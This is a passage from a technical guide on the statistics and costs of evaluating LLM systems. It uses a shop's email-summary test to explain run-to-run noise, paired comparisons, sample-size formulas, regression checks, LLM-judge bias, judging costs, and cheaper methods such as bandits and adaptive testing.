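Run-to-run variation was much larger in an open-ended safety test in *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026). One language model plays a user and questions the tested model over several turns, and another grades the conversation for safety. They ran each of eight Norwegian scenarios ten times and rescaled the grades to a 0–100 scale. For models with their safety training intact, a scenario's score from a single run differed from its ten-run average by 8.3 points on average. With nine runs, the gap was 0.9 points.

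This fall is less impressive than it looks, because the nine runs are among the ten that make up the reference. Leaving out one run shifts the average by exactly a ninth of that run's distance from it, and a ninth of 8.3 is 0.9. The ten-run average is itself uncertain, and typically differs by about a third of 8.3, or 2.8 points, from the average that endless runs of the scenario would give.

Repeating runs was still a sensible use of the budget because the researchers limit their claims to a fixed set of scenarios. They later used 36 scenarios to compare sizes of the Borealis model. The 12-billion-parameter version scored 42.3 and the 27-billion-parameter version scored 43.7, with standard deviations between runs of 4.4 and 5.0 points. Even with ten runs, each average has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 1.4-point difference may well be chance. The researchers would also need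 more scenarios to show which version is safer in other situations.

### Comparing two systems on the same emails

A shop choosing between two systems needs to know the difference between their scores. If each system gets different emails, one of them may simply get the easier set. In a paired comparison, both get the same emails, and the calculation uses the difference in score on each one:

standard error of the difference = standard deviation of the case-by-case differences / √C

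Suppose the shop tests systems A and B on the same 200 emails. Both are right on 133 and both are wrong on 33. Only A is right on 27 and only B is right on 7, so A scores 80% and B scores 70%. A's score minus B's is 1 on 27 emails, −1 on 7 and 0 on the rest. These differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, so the standard error of the 10-point gap is 2.8 points. If the shop had tested each system on a separate set of 200 emails, the standard error would have been 4.3 points.

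Pairing also makes repetition more useful. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that run-to-run variance usually exceeded the variance between cases. The apparent conflict with Zhou and colleagues arises because they measured single scores. In a paired comparison, much of the variation in difficulty cancels because both systems tend to struggle with the same emails. The run-to-run variation remains because it is independent for each system.

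If A and B each have a within-case variance of 0.05, variation between runs accounts for 0.10 of the 0.16 variance in the differences. Running each system five times cuts that 0.10 to 0.02, which halves the total to 0.08. For a single system's score, five runs would reduce the variance only from 0.21 to 0.17. Doubling the number of emails would also halve the variance of the mean difference, and it would take twice as many summaries rather than five times as many. Repeated runs are therefore worthwhile mainly when new emails are scarce or expensive.

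Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. If an evaluator runs each model once and ignores the pairing, two models that each solve about half of the problems have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing alone or averaging many runs alone lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Temperature affects whether more of the variation comes from differences between cases or between runs. On another coding test, differences between cases dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and differences between runs at 0.8. All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, so this pattern may not hold for emails or summaries.

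### Choosing the number of emails

Before running a test, the shop should decide what difference would be large enough to matter. It should also decide how often it can accept being wrong. By convention, evaluators accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, called the significance level. They also want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size, called the power. For a paired comparison, Miller gives a formula that comes to this at those two settings:

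number of cases = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the differences / (difference to detect)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the variance is 0.16, and detecting a difference of 10 points takes (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.16 / 0.10² ≈ 125 emails. Halving the difference quadruples the number of emails needed, so detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 1,400.

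In Miller's own example, the standard deviation is slightly smaller, at 0.33, and detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. Miller therefore suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000 questions. When the number of questions is fixed, the formula can give the smallest difference the test can detect. Under assumptions Miller considers reasonable, a test of 198 questions can detect a difference of 13.2 points with one run per question, or 7.5 points with ten.

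Unpaired comparisons need more test cases than paired ones. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), a study of flattery in chatbots' replies, calculated that distinguishing a rate of 50% from one of 57% would take 796 replies per group. The study used 1,000 prompts for each set of tests.

The shop won't know the standard deviation of the differences until it has tried both systems, so it should first run a pilot on perhaps 50 emails. If the full test would need more emails than the shop can test, it can aim to detect only a larger difference or accept that the result may be inconclusive. A test of 125 emails meant to detect a 3-point difference would usually be inconclusive.

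### Noticing that a system has become worse

After an update, the shop reruns its fixed set of emails to check whether the system got worse. For this kind of check, *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The test counts only the flips, which are emails where one of the old and new versions passes and the other fails. If the update made the system neither better nor worse overall, each flip is equally likely to go either way.

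Suppose the number of correct summaries falls from 170 to 160 out of 200. If 14 summaries got worse and 4 got better, the update has probably done harm, because 18 coin tosses give at least 14 heads only 1.5% of the time. But the score would also fall by ten if 30 summaries got worse and 20 got better. That would be much weaker evidence of harm, because 50 tosses give at least 30 heads 10% of the time.

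Some flips occur even when nothing important has changed. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 questions, then repeated the run and tried changes that should be harmless, such as using different hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the results flipped, but gains and losses roughly balanced, and the test did not flag a difference. It did flag a more efficient way of running the model that lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

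They also flagged a drop of only 0.3 points for a 70-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 questions, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The researchers used three versions of the statistical test and flagged a drop if any of them reached the 5% level. The strongest result had a 2.5% probability of arising by chance, which would miss the 1.7% threshold that allows for three attempts.

Those three versions differ in how they combine results from several sets of cases, such as a shop's emails about damage, refunds and late deliveries. Pooling all the flips works best if an update does a little harm in every set. If it harms only one set, looking at the worst drop works better, with an allowance for having picked the worst. Fisher's method, which combines the probabilities from the separate sets, does reasonably well in both situations.

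For summaries graded from 1 to 5 rather than pass or fail, Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test. In its usual form, a program randomly swaps each email's old and new grades, thousands of times, and counts how often the average falls by at least as much as it did with the real grades. Converting the grades into passes and fails would be simpler but would lose information.

An update that raises no alarm may still be harmful. If 9% of 200 emails flip, the standard error of the difference is √(0.09 / 200) = 2.1 points, so the test could easily miss a real drop of 3 points. To claim that nothing important has changed, the shop should decide in advance how large a drop it can tolerate and check that the whole margin of error stays within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that sets such limits. It also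 compares two samples from the same unchanged model to check that the method doesn't find a difference where there is none.

### Twenty comparisons at once

A shop that tests for deterioration every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year. The same problem arises when it makes many comparisons on one day. Suppose the shop compares 20 new prompt templates with its current one, and all of them are just as good. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Comparisons that use the same emails aren't fully independent, which changes the figure but doesn't remove the problem.

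The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons, so that each has to meet a threshold of 0.25%. Holm's method is less strict. It applies a threshold of 5%/20 to the strongest result, 5%/19 to the next and so on, and stops at the first result that misses its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences it reports, which is enough if the shop only wants a shortlist for further testing. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies either Holm's method or Benjamini-Hochberg to every pair, including those a user might prefer not to report.

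These corrections make it harder to detect real differences. At the 0.25% level, finding a 10-point difference takes about 240 emails instead of 125.

Choosing the highest score is risky even without a formal test, because the winner among 20 similar templates is likely to be one that scored well by luck. Messing estimated the size of this effect on Chatbot Arena, where developers had privately tested 27 versions of Llama 4 before its launch. With about 160 human votes per model, publishing only the best of 27 equally good versions would add about 45 points to the rating. Replacing the voters with a single LLM judge and a single judging prompt would increase the gain to 56 points. To avoid being misled, the shop can retest the winning template on emails it didn't use to make the choice.

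### No failures in 300 emails

Suppose the shop's staff read summaries of 300 different emails and find none that reverses the customer's request. If the system made this mistake in 1% of cases, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The shop can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. But it can't rule out a rate just under 1%, which at 1,000 emails a day would mislead the support staff about nearly ten customers a day.

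If no case fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of independent cases. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 emails with no reversals. One failure in 300 emails would raise the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

Repeated runs can't replace independent cases here. Sixty emails with five runs each also give 300 summaries, but the system may reverse a customer's request only when the email mentions two orders. If none of the 60 emails mentions two orders, more runs on them won't reveal the fault.

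An LLM judge makes rare failures harder to count, because its false alarms outnumber them. A judge that passes 90% of good summaries and 20% of bad ones would fail 10% of the summaries from a perfect system. If the system instead reversed the request in 1% of its summaries, the judge would fail 0.99 × 10% + 0.01 × 80% = 10.7%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a test that uses a small set of human labels to adjust its threshold to account for the judge's errors. But telling 10.7% from 10% with 80% power would take roughly 12,000 emails, even if the shop knew the judge's error rates exactly.

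Reading only the summaries the judge fails, about 30 of 300, would be easier for staff. If they found no reversed request among them, the upper limit would be about 1.2% instead of 1%, because the judge misses a fifth of the bad summaries.

### Why more emails don't correct a judge

These formulas estimate how far the average grade might be from the average over unlimited test cases. They don't show whether the grades are right. If a judge gives every system five points too many, a larger test will only measure the inflated score more precisely.

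*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of error with the others. Five models answered the 80 open-ended questions in MT-Bench, and the same five models graded all the answers from 1 to 10. For GPT-5.2's answers, the variance was 0.63 between questions, 0.08 between runs and 0.56 from other noise. With one run per question and one judge, these add up to 1.27, and averaging over the 80 questions reduces this to 0.016. The choice of judge adds a variance of 0.34, which more questions don't reduce.

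A judge that inflates two systems' scores equally doesn't change the difference between them, but the judges in this study favored the two systems to different degrees. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored Gemini 3 Flash 2.7 points above Qwen 2.5 7B, and GPT-5.2 scored it 2.1 points above. Qwen gave Gemini and itself the same score, 8.02. Adding more questions would not remove this disagreement.

A large test with one judge can be more misleading than a small one, because its narrow margin of error looks trustworthy. Messing simulated this with matches from Chatbot Arena, using the average over three judges and five judging prompts as the target. A 95% margin based on one judge and one prompt should contain the target 95% of the time. The margin came reasonably close to that rate with 100 matches, but with 2,000 it contained the target only 78% of the time, because it had narrowed around one judge's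 ratings.

Collecting more votes also doesn't eliminate the advantage of publishing the best of 27 versions of a model. Messing projects that with 3,464 votes per model, this advantage would fall from 45 rating points to 10 if people vote, but only from 56 to 41 if a single language model judges using one prompt.

Using several judges reduces the errors on which they differ. But Zhu and colleagues measured each judge's bias against the panel's average, so they would not have counted a preference as bias if all five judges shared it, such as a preference for long answers. The shop can detect a shared preference only by comparing the panel's grades with grades from people. A few hundred human grades will be more useful for this than another 10,000 emails graded by the same judges.

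## How does the cost grow with models, prompts and criteria?

The shop can afford a few hundred human grades when it compares two systems. But it may want to try five models with eight prompt templates each, which makes 40 systems. If it also repeats every run and grades several criteria separately, its staff could not keep up.

### Counting the judgements

Two formulas give the number of texts the shop has to generate and the number of judgements it has to collect:

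outputs = N models × M prompt templates × C test cases × R runs

judgements = outputs × K criteria × V judge repeats

Suppose the shop runs each of its 40 systems three times on each of 200 emails. That gives 40 × 200 × 3 = 24,000 summaries. An LLM judge grades each summary on six criteria, twice per criterion because its grades vary, which gives 24,000 × 6 × 2 = 288,000 judgements.

If each judgement takes one call to the judge and a call costs $0.004, the total is $1,152. A person might need three minutes to read an email and its summary and grade the summary once on all six criteria. Grading all 24,000 summaries would then take 1,200 hours, or 30 weeks of full-time work, and cost $48,000 at $40 an hour.

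Raising one factor slightly adds little to the cost of the judge. For example, a seventh criterion adds $192. But the increases compound, so doubling all six factors multiplies the cost by 64, to about $74,000.

### Why the factors multiply

The shop could skip most of these systems if a template that worked well on one model worked well on every model. It could try all eight templates on one model, then try the best template on the other four models. It would then test 12 systems instead of 40.

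*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* reports an experiment in which this would have gone wrong. Two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, each did three kinds of task with five versions of the prompt. They extracted details such as invoice amounts into a strict data format, answered questions from supplied documents with citations, and followed instructions about matters such as length. The basic prompt only described the task. The other versions added one of the following:

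- a short wrapper about following instructions
- generic rules at the end of the user's message
- a full set of standing instructions, of the kind that guides to prompt writing recommend
- general guidance that explicitly left the task's own rules in force

Scripts checked the outputs, and a case passed only if it met every check. The table gives the number of passes out of 30.

| Model and task | Basic | Wrapper | Generic rules | Full instructions | Guidance |
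|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, extraction | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama, cited answers | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama, following instructions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen, extraction | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen, cited answers | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen, following instructions | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

The generic rules slightly improved Llama's cited answers, from 19 passes to 22, but cut Qwen's from 26 to 9, so a developer who tested only Llama would have missed the drop. The effect also depended on the task. The full instructions improved extraction for both models but made their cited answers worse.

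The experiment was small and used models that are now old. Each case was run only once, and differences of three passes could easily be chance. The scripts checked cited answers only for citation marks and expected terms, so an answer could pass without being faithful to its sources. But the fall from 26 to 9 is too large to be chance, and it shows that one model's results can be a poor guide to another's.

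### What a judgement costs

Providers charge by the token, usually at a higher rate for output than for input:

cost of a call = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

*Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) calculates the cost per call for a judge of customer-support answers. A call with 3,000 input tokens at $3 per million and 400 output tokens at $12 per million costs about 1.4 cents. *SP^2DPO* (2026) adds a multiplier for retrying failed calls and warns that judging can dominate an experiment's budget.

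The assumed $0.004 is realistic for short texts. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), judges decided whether entries in two databases referred to the same thing, and 153,000 calls cost $577.17, or $0.0038 each. But prices vary widely between judges. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured the fees of several judges on the same 120 judgements. The last column of the table applies these prices to the shop's 288,000 judgements.

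| Judge | Price per 1,000 judgements | Shop's bill |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | $0.044 | $13 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $0.39 | $112 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.04 | $1,452 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $5.89 | $1,696 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $12.18 | $3,508 |

JEV is a decision model, so it returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The other judges also gave only a verdict and probabilities, so a judge that explains its grades would cost more. Cheap conventional models have come close to JEV's price. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) puts Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.07 to $0.29 per thousand judgements, so the shop would pay $20 to $84.

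Longer texts cost more because the judge has to read them again for every criterion. *Autorubric* (2026) reports paying $130.06 for 5,586 judgements of research reports, or 2.3 cents each. At that price the shop would pay about $6,700. The rubric also adds length. *RubriX* (2026) points out that a judge whose prompt describes every grade has to process all the descriptions each time.

The shop could instead ask for all six criteria in one call, which cuts the number of calls to 48,000. The cost falls by a smaller proportion, since each call contains more instructions and returns more grades. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) note in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that a separate call for each criterion raises the cost far less than it raises the number of calls. They still use separate calls for their main results because, when one call covers every criterion, a good impression on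 one can raise the grades on others.

### Comparing every pair

Pairwise comparison makes the count grow faster. The number of pairs is:

pairs = systems × (systems − 1) / 2

Forty systems make 780 pairs. Comparing each pair's summaries of 200 emails in both orders takes 780 × 200 × 2 = 312,000 judgements for a single criterion, even with one run per system. Scoring the same summaries one at a time would take 40 × 200 = 8,000 judgements. With 80 systems, the number of scores would double to 16,000, but the number of comparisons would roughly quadruple to 1,264,000.

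*MatrixReward* (2026) reports how many calls to a judge were needed in a project that used the judge's verdicts to train a model. For each group of responses, scoring each response on its own took 8 calls, comparing all pairs took 28, and comparing all pairs on each criterion separately took 112. Asking about all the criteria in one call per pair brought the number back to 28 and used 74% fewer tokens, but it lowered the trained model's average score on four tests by 0.79 points.

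It would be impractical for people to compare every pair. If each comparison takes three minutes and is done in only one order, comparing all 780 pairs on each of 200 emails would take 7,800 hours and cost $312,000.

### What real evaluations have cost

Grading short answers by machine can be cheap even on a large scale. *VLURes* (Atuhurra, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models understand images with accompanying articles. Ten models did eight tasks in four languages, with four prompt settings and 1,000 items per language, for a total of 1,280,000 responses. Judging each response once with Gemini 1.5 Pro cost $1,191.20 in total, less than a tenth of a cent per call. Human grading at the shop's rate of $2 per output would have cost $2.56 million. The machine cost stayed low partly because each response got only one call. Three runs and six separate criteria would have required about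 23 million calls.

Tasks that take an AI agent many steps are far more expensive to evaluate. PaperBench asks agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and its rubrics contain 8,316 criteria. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), running an agent based on OpenAI's o1 costs about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for the set. Grading with a smaller model, o3-mini, costs $66 per paper, or $1,320 for the set. That is about 16 cents per criterion, 40 times the shop's assumed price. With o1 as the judge, grading would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 for the set, about twice the cost of running the agent.

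The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks in nine tests, using nine models. This paid for one run of each combination. The article estimates that eight runs of each would cost about $320,000, and reports that the leaderboard has paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability. Spending more didn't always improve results. On one web-browsing test, an agent that cost $1,577 to run succeeded on 40% of tasks, while another that cost $171 succeeded on 42%.

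Judges add to the cost even on ordinary tests. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) estimates what it would cost to repeat about 230,000 evaluations whose results it collected. The estimate assumes 1,000 short questions per evaluation and 60% more tokens when a judge grades the answers. The total ranges from about $4,000 for a cheap model without a judge to about $370,000 for an expensive model with one, of which the judge accounts for about $138,000. The judge's share would be much larger for the shop, which makes 12 judge calls per summary and has to resend the email with each one.

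Writing the test cases also costs money. For OpenAI's GDPval, professionals wrote 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, estimate that these tasks cost more than $500,000 to produce, or roughly $380 each. They had a language model write many of the requests for their own test, and they estimate that the test's requests cost under $1,000 to produce. But they concede that GDPval's tasks are better, because those tasks test harder skills and resemble real work products more closely.

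Writing a rubric for each case is another such cost. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), an agent studied each programming project and wrote a rubric for the task. The median cost was $0.29, or $0.90 without the provider's discount for repeated text. The shop would pay for a task or rubric once, however many systems it tests. So adding test cases can be the most expensive way to enlarge a small evaluation, while adding models costs the most in a large one.

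### Which changes force a new test

The shop has to pay again whenever it rewords a template, a provider retires a model or releases a new one, or the staff notice a fault that no criterion covers. The table shows what each change costs if the shop keeps testing all 40 systems.

| Change | New outputs | New judgements | Judge's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reworded template | 3,000 | 36,000 | $144 |
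| One new or replacement model | 4,800 | 57,600 | $230 |
| Twenty new emails | 2,400 | 28,800 | $115 |
| One new criterion | 0 | 48,000 | $192 |
| A new judge or reworded rubric | 0 | 288,000 | $1,152 |

Replacing a model takes as much work as adding one, because a prompt template that suited the old model may not suit the new one. Adding a criterion doesn't require new summaries if the shop has saved the old ones.

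Suppose that in a year the shop rewords one template a week, tries six new models, adds four criteria and changes its judge twice. Using the judge would cost about $12,000, ten times the cost of the original test. Having people grade just the reworded templates and new models would cost about $370,000. The shop can spend much less once it has settled on one system, because testing a reworded template takes only 600 summaries and costs $29.

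Companies that train models face the same problem on a larger scale. Li and colleagues note that the cost of the judge recurs with every new checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives the example of Pythia, a set of 16 research models with 154 checkpoints each. Testing all 2,464 checkpoints could cost more than the main training, according to a study it cites.

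### Why a new judge makes old scores useless

Changing the judge is the most expensive event in the table because it affects every score the shop already has. Suppose a system's summaries averaged 4.1 out of 5 in March, and 4.3 in June with a cheaper judge. To find out whether the system has improved, the shop has to rescore the March summaries with the new judge. If they now average 4.4, the system has become slightly worse.

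This happened with the research reports in *Autorubric*. Gemini 3 Flash, which cost about a sixth as much as the other judge, gave all three systems higher scores. The systems stayed in the same order, but their scores rose by different amounts, so the shop couldn't correct its old scores by adding a fixed amount to each.

Rewording the rubric can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues had JEV repeat 48 judgements twice with the same rubric, and none of its verdicts changed. When they paraphrased the rubric, four of the 48 verdicts (about 8%) changed. A shift of that size could hide a modest improvement in the summaries or be mistaken for one.

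Even a change to the rule in a grading script can reverse a conclusion. An earlier version of *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, then titled *When "Better" Prompts Hurt*, accepted correctly formatted data even if the model had put other text around it. Llama passed all 20 extraction cases with the basic prompt and 18 with the full instructions, so the instructions seemed to do slight harm. The later version accepted only responses that contained nothing but the data. It used 30 cases, including the same 20, and Llama passed none of the 30 with the basic prompt and 28 with the full instructions. Other details may have changed between the versions, but the stricter rule is probably the main reason for the reversal. Either rule can be reasonable, depending on whether the software that receives the data can handle extra text.

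Scores from different organisations have the same weakness. Batzner and colleagues cite LLaMA 65B, which has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the multiple-choice test MMLU because the test was run with different software. They also found that published results often omit the settings needed to explain such gaps. Across 31 reporting formats, an average of only 23% of results included the temperature.

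The shop can regrade only the summaries it has saved, so it should keep them, along with the rubric and judge version used for each grade. If people graded the original 24,000 summaries, regrading them with a substantially new rubric could cost another $48,000.

### Too noisy to guide a change, or too expensive

These costs affect how people build products. A team might wonder whether adding a fact-checking step would improve its research assistant, and many teams use an LLM judge to answer such questions. In a letter called *We Need Better Evals for LLM Applications*, Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, writes that he found this better than nothing, but sometimes too noisy to tell whether a change had helped.

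The letter also works out a typical bill. At $10 per million input tokens, a 1,000-token query costs one cent, so a developer who tries 20 ideas in a day on 1,000 examples each spends $200. Development costs on many of Ng's projects were negligible until the team began testing this way. The $200 covers only the queries, and grading the 20,000 outputs as the shop does, with 12 judgements each at $0.004, would add $960.

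Reducing noise takes more emails, which raises the cost. Small changes to a prompt often bring small gains, and detecting a gain of 3 points can take about 1,400 emails. Testing 20 ideas on that many would take 336,000 judgements and cost $1,344 a day, more than the shop's whole test of 40 systems. If the developer uses only 100 emails, they will miss most real improvements of that size.

Evaluation also takes time. Ng reports that a test on 1,000 examples can take from tens of minutes to hours. Li and colleagues measured a median of 1.89 seconds per judgement for GPT-6 Astra, so the shop's 288,000 judgements would take about 150 hours one after another. Sending 50 at a time would cut this to about three hours, if the provider allows it. A developer who waits three hours for each result can try only two or three ideas in a working day.

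### Would cheaper tokens solve the problem?

For short texts, cost is largely a temporary problem, since tokens keep getting cheaper. At $0.10 per million input tokens, the price that Batzner and colleagues assume for a cheap model, Ng's $200 day would cost $2. JEV could make all of the shop's judgements for $13, and even GPT-6 Astra would cost far less than people. For a shop that only wants to grade one-line summaries, the accuracy of the grades is a bigger concern than the price of the calls.

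But the cheapest judges are not always good enough. On ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers, JEV and GPT-6 Astra were both 92.5% accurate. On the harder pairs in JudgeBench, JEV scored 78.6% and GPT-6 Astra scored 93.1%. For some open-ended texts, paying more didn't help much. Li and colleagues had JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 look for false statements in 200 general responses without a source to check them against. The judges agreed with the human labels only 54 to 56% of the time, and guessing would give about 50%.

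Using several cheap judges doesn't fix this if they make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the judge JEV with three inexpensive language models on human-graded data. For the errors JEV made with the most confidence, the other judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

Cheaper tokens also lower the cost of evaluating agents by less, because agents may need long stretches of computer time. In MLE-Bench, a test from OpenAI, an agent spends 24 hours on each of 75 data-science competitions. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that renting the graphics chips for one run costs $2,700, not including tokens. Agents also tend to get longer and harder tasks as they improve, which offsets some of the savings from cheaper tokens.

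Expert time doesn't get cheaper when tokens do. GDPval's experts made 1,980 comparisons per model, which took more than an hour each on average. At the shop's rate of $40 an hour, that would cost at least $79,000 per model, unless experts ranked several models' work in the same session. Such experienced people would surely charge more than $40 an hour.

People also have to check the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2024), an early study of how well LLM judges match people, used $24 of OpenAI credits and 26 hours of human work for its final experiments. At $40 an hour, that work would cost $1,040. For the shop, having staff grade 200 summaries from each of 40 systems would take 400 hours and cost $16,000, almost 14 times the judge's original cost. The shop could have staff grade only the two systems that the judge ranks highest, for $800, but it would be relying on an unchecked judge to choose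 them.

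## Which shortcuts cut the cost without changing the answer?

The shop's full test of 40 systems takes 288,000 judgements, most of them on systems too weak to win. If the shop only wants to pick the best system, it can skip many of these judgements, but it is hard to know in advance which ones.

### Dropping weak systems early

The shop could start with a quick screen. Each of the 40 systems summarises 30 emails once, and the judge gives each summary a single overall grade, which takes 40 × 30 = 1,200 judgements. Only the best four systems then get the full test of 200 emails, three runs, six criteria and two judge repeats, which takes 4 × 200 × 3 × 6 × 2 = 28,800 judgements. The total is 30,000, about a tenth of the original number, and the cost of judging falls from $1,152 to $120.

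The screen can drop the best system. If the email-by-email differences between two systems have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error over 30 emails is 0.4/√30, or 7 points. A system that is 20 points worse than the best will almost never beat it in the screen, but one that is 5 points worse will about a quarter of the time. If ten systems are each 5 points worse and the rest are far behind, the best system misses the top four in roughly three screens out of ten. The shop would then install a system that gets 50 more summaries wrong for every 1,000 emails. Keeping ten systems instead of four reduces this risk to about 1%, but raises the total to 73,200 judgements.

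A bandit algorithm avoids a fixed cut by deciding after every result which system to test next. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, because a gambler also wants to find the best machine without wasting coins on the others. Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, give each system an optimistic score:

optimistic score = average so far + √(1 / number of cases tried)

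The program always tests the system with the highest optimistic score, on a random new case. Suppose system A has averaged 0.80 over 100 emails, B has averaged 0.75 over 16, and C has averaged 0.40 over 16. Their optimistic scores are 0.90, 1.00 and 0.65. The program tests B next, because B could still be better than A. It will probably never test C again.

Another version of the method also predicts the results of tests it hasn't run. It treats the scores as a table with a row for each system and a column for each case, and assumes that each score is roughly a number for the system multiplied by a number for the case. If this were exactly true, 239 scores would be enough to fill in all 8,000 cells for 40 systems and 200 emails. In practice, the method tests a random 5% of the cells and fits the table 64 times, leaving out different scores each time. It then picks a promising system and tests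 it on the cases where the 64 tables differ most.

Zhou and colleagues tried both methods on six complete tables of scores, so they already knew which system scored highest. In one table, GPT-4 Turbo had graded 153 models on 805 open-ended requests. Both methods reliably found the best model, or one about as good, using 8% of the grades, while simpler methods such as random sampling needed 80 to 90%. The savings were smaller when the leading systems had similar scores. Finding the best of 205 prompts for one model took more than 20% of the results, though guessing the missing scores helped in that case. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on cheaper evaluation, warns that telling very close models apart may take almost the full test.

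A bandit also provides little information about the systems it stops testing, so it suits a shop that wants only the best system rather than a full ranking. The shop should still retest the winner on new emails.

### Stopping when the result looks good

A shop that checks its results as they come in, and stops as soon as one system is significantly ahead, is more likely to find a difference that isn't real. Suppose two systems are equally good, and the shop tests for a difference at the 5% significance level. If it checks once, after 200 emails, it has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it checks after every 40 emails, up to 200, and stops at the first significant result, the chance is about 14%. With 20 evenly spaced checks, it is about 25%.

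This happens because the measured difference drifts up and down by chance. The more often the shop checks, the more likely it is to stop at a high point and miss the later drop.

Stopping early also exaggerates real differences. With a standard deviation of 0.4, a difference has to reach about 12 points to be significant after 40 emails. If one system is really 5 points better and the test stops at that point in its favour, the shop will believe the lead is at least 12 points.

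The simplest remedy is to fix the number of emails in advance. If the shop wants to be able to stop early, it can plan five checks and require a significance level of about 1.6% at each, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. *Are We Testing Too Much?* also covers methods that remain valid however often the evaluator checks. Both approaches require stronger evidence to stop early, so they save less than careless stopping appears to.

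### Choosing the most informative cases

Instead of dropping systems, the shop can drop emails. An email that every system summarises correctly does nothing to rank them, and neither does one that every system gets wrong. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, turns this into a formula. It gives each system an ability and each test case a difficulty:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−a(ability − difficulty))

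This is the Bradley-Terry curve with a test case in place of the rival system. The number a, called the discrimination, sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The information that a case gives about a system's ability is:

information = a² × probability of success × (1 − probability of success)

With a = 1, an email that the system has a 50% chance of getting right gives 0.25 units of information. One with a 95% chance gives about 0.05, so the shop would need about five of those to learn as much. An adaptive test estimates the system's ability, runs the case that is most informative at that ability, updates the estimate and repeats, so strong systems soon get harder cases and weak ones easier cases.

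Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extended this method from right-or-wrong answers to continuous scores, such as ROUGE or an LLM judge's grades rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The curve now gives the expected score, and actual scores vary around it:

variance of the score = k × expected score × (1 − expected score)

The constant k measures how noisy the scores are, and the program estimates it from earlier results. The most informative case is still one where the expected score is about 0.5.

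The researchers tested this on five tasks, including summarisation and translation, by ranking groups of four models. The adaptive test used an average of 87 outputs per group, or 2% of the full set. Its rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.75 with the full results, compared with 0.62 for random cases using the same number of outputs. Four models make six pairs, so the adaptive test put an average of about 0.8 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 1.1 for random cases, which is a useful but modest gain. The adaptive test also flagged the pairs it couldn't separate, about half of the total, and ordered about 99% of the others correctly.

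The 2% leaves out calibration, which requires running other models on the full set of cases to learn how difficult each case is. Balkır and colleagues estimate that the savings make up for this after about 70 model evaluations. An organisation that ranks new models every week might reach that number, but one that tests 40 systems once would not.

Other methods need less preparation. In *Scales++*, Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate how much each question relies on each of 16 skills and kinds of knowledge, such as logical reasoning, then picked a varied sample of questions. Using 0.25% of the questions in a collection of six tests, they predicted models' full scores with an average error of 3.2 points. That is accurate enough to follow a model's progress during training but not to distinguish models with similar scores.

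The shop could also pick emails at random. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that most random subsets give nearly the same score as the full test, but a few are far off. A shop that draws only one subset can't tell whether it is one of those few.

### Why agents save less

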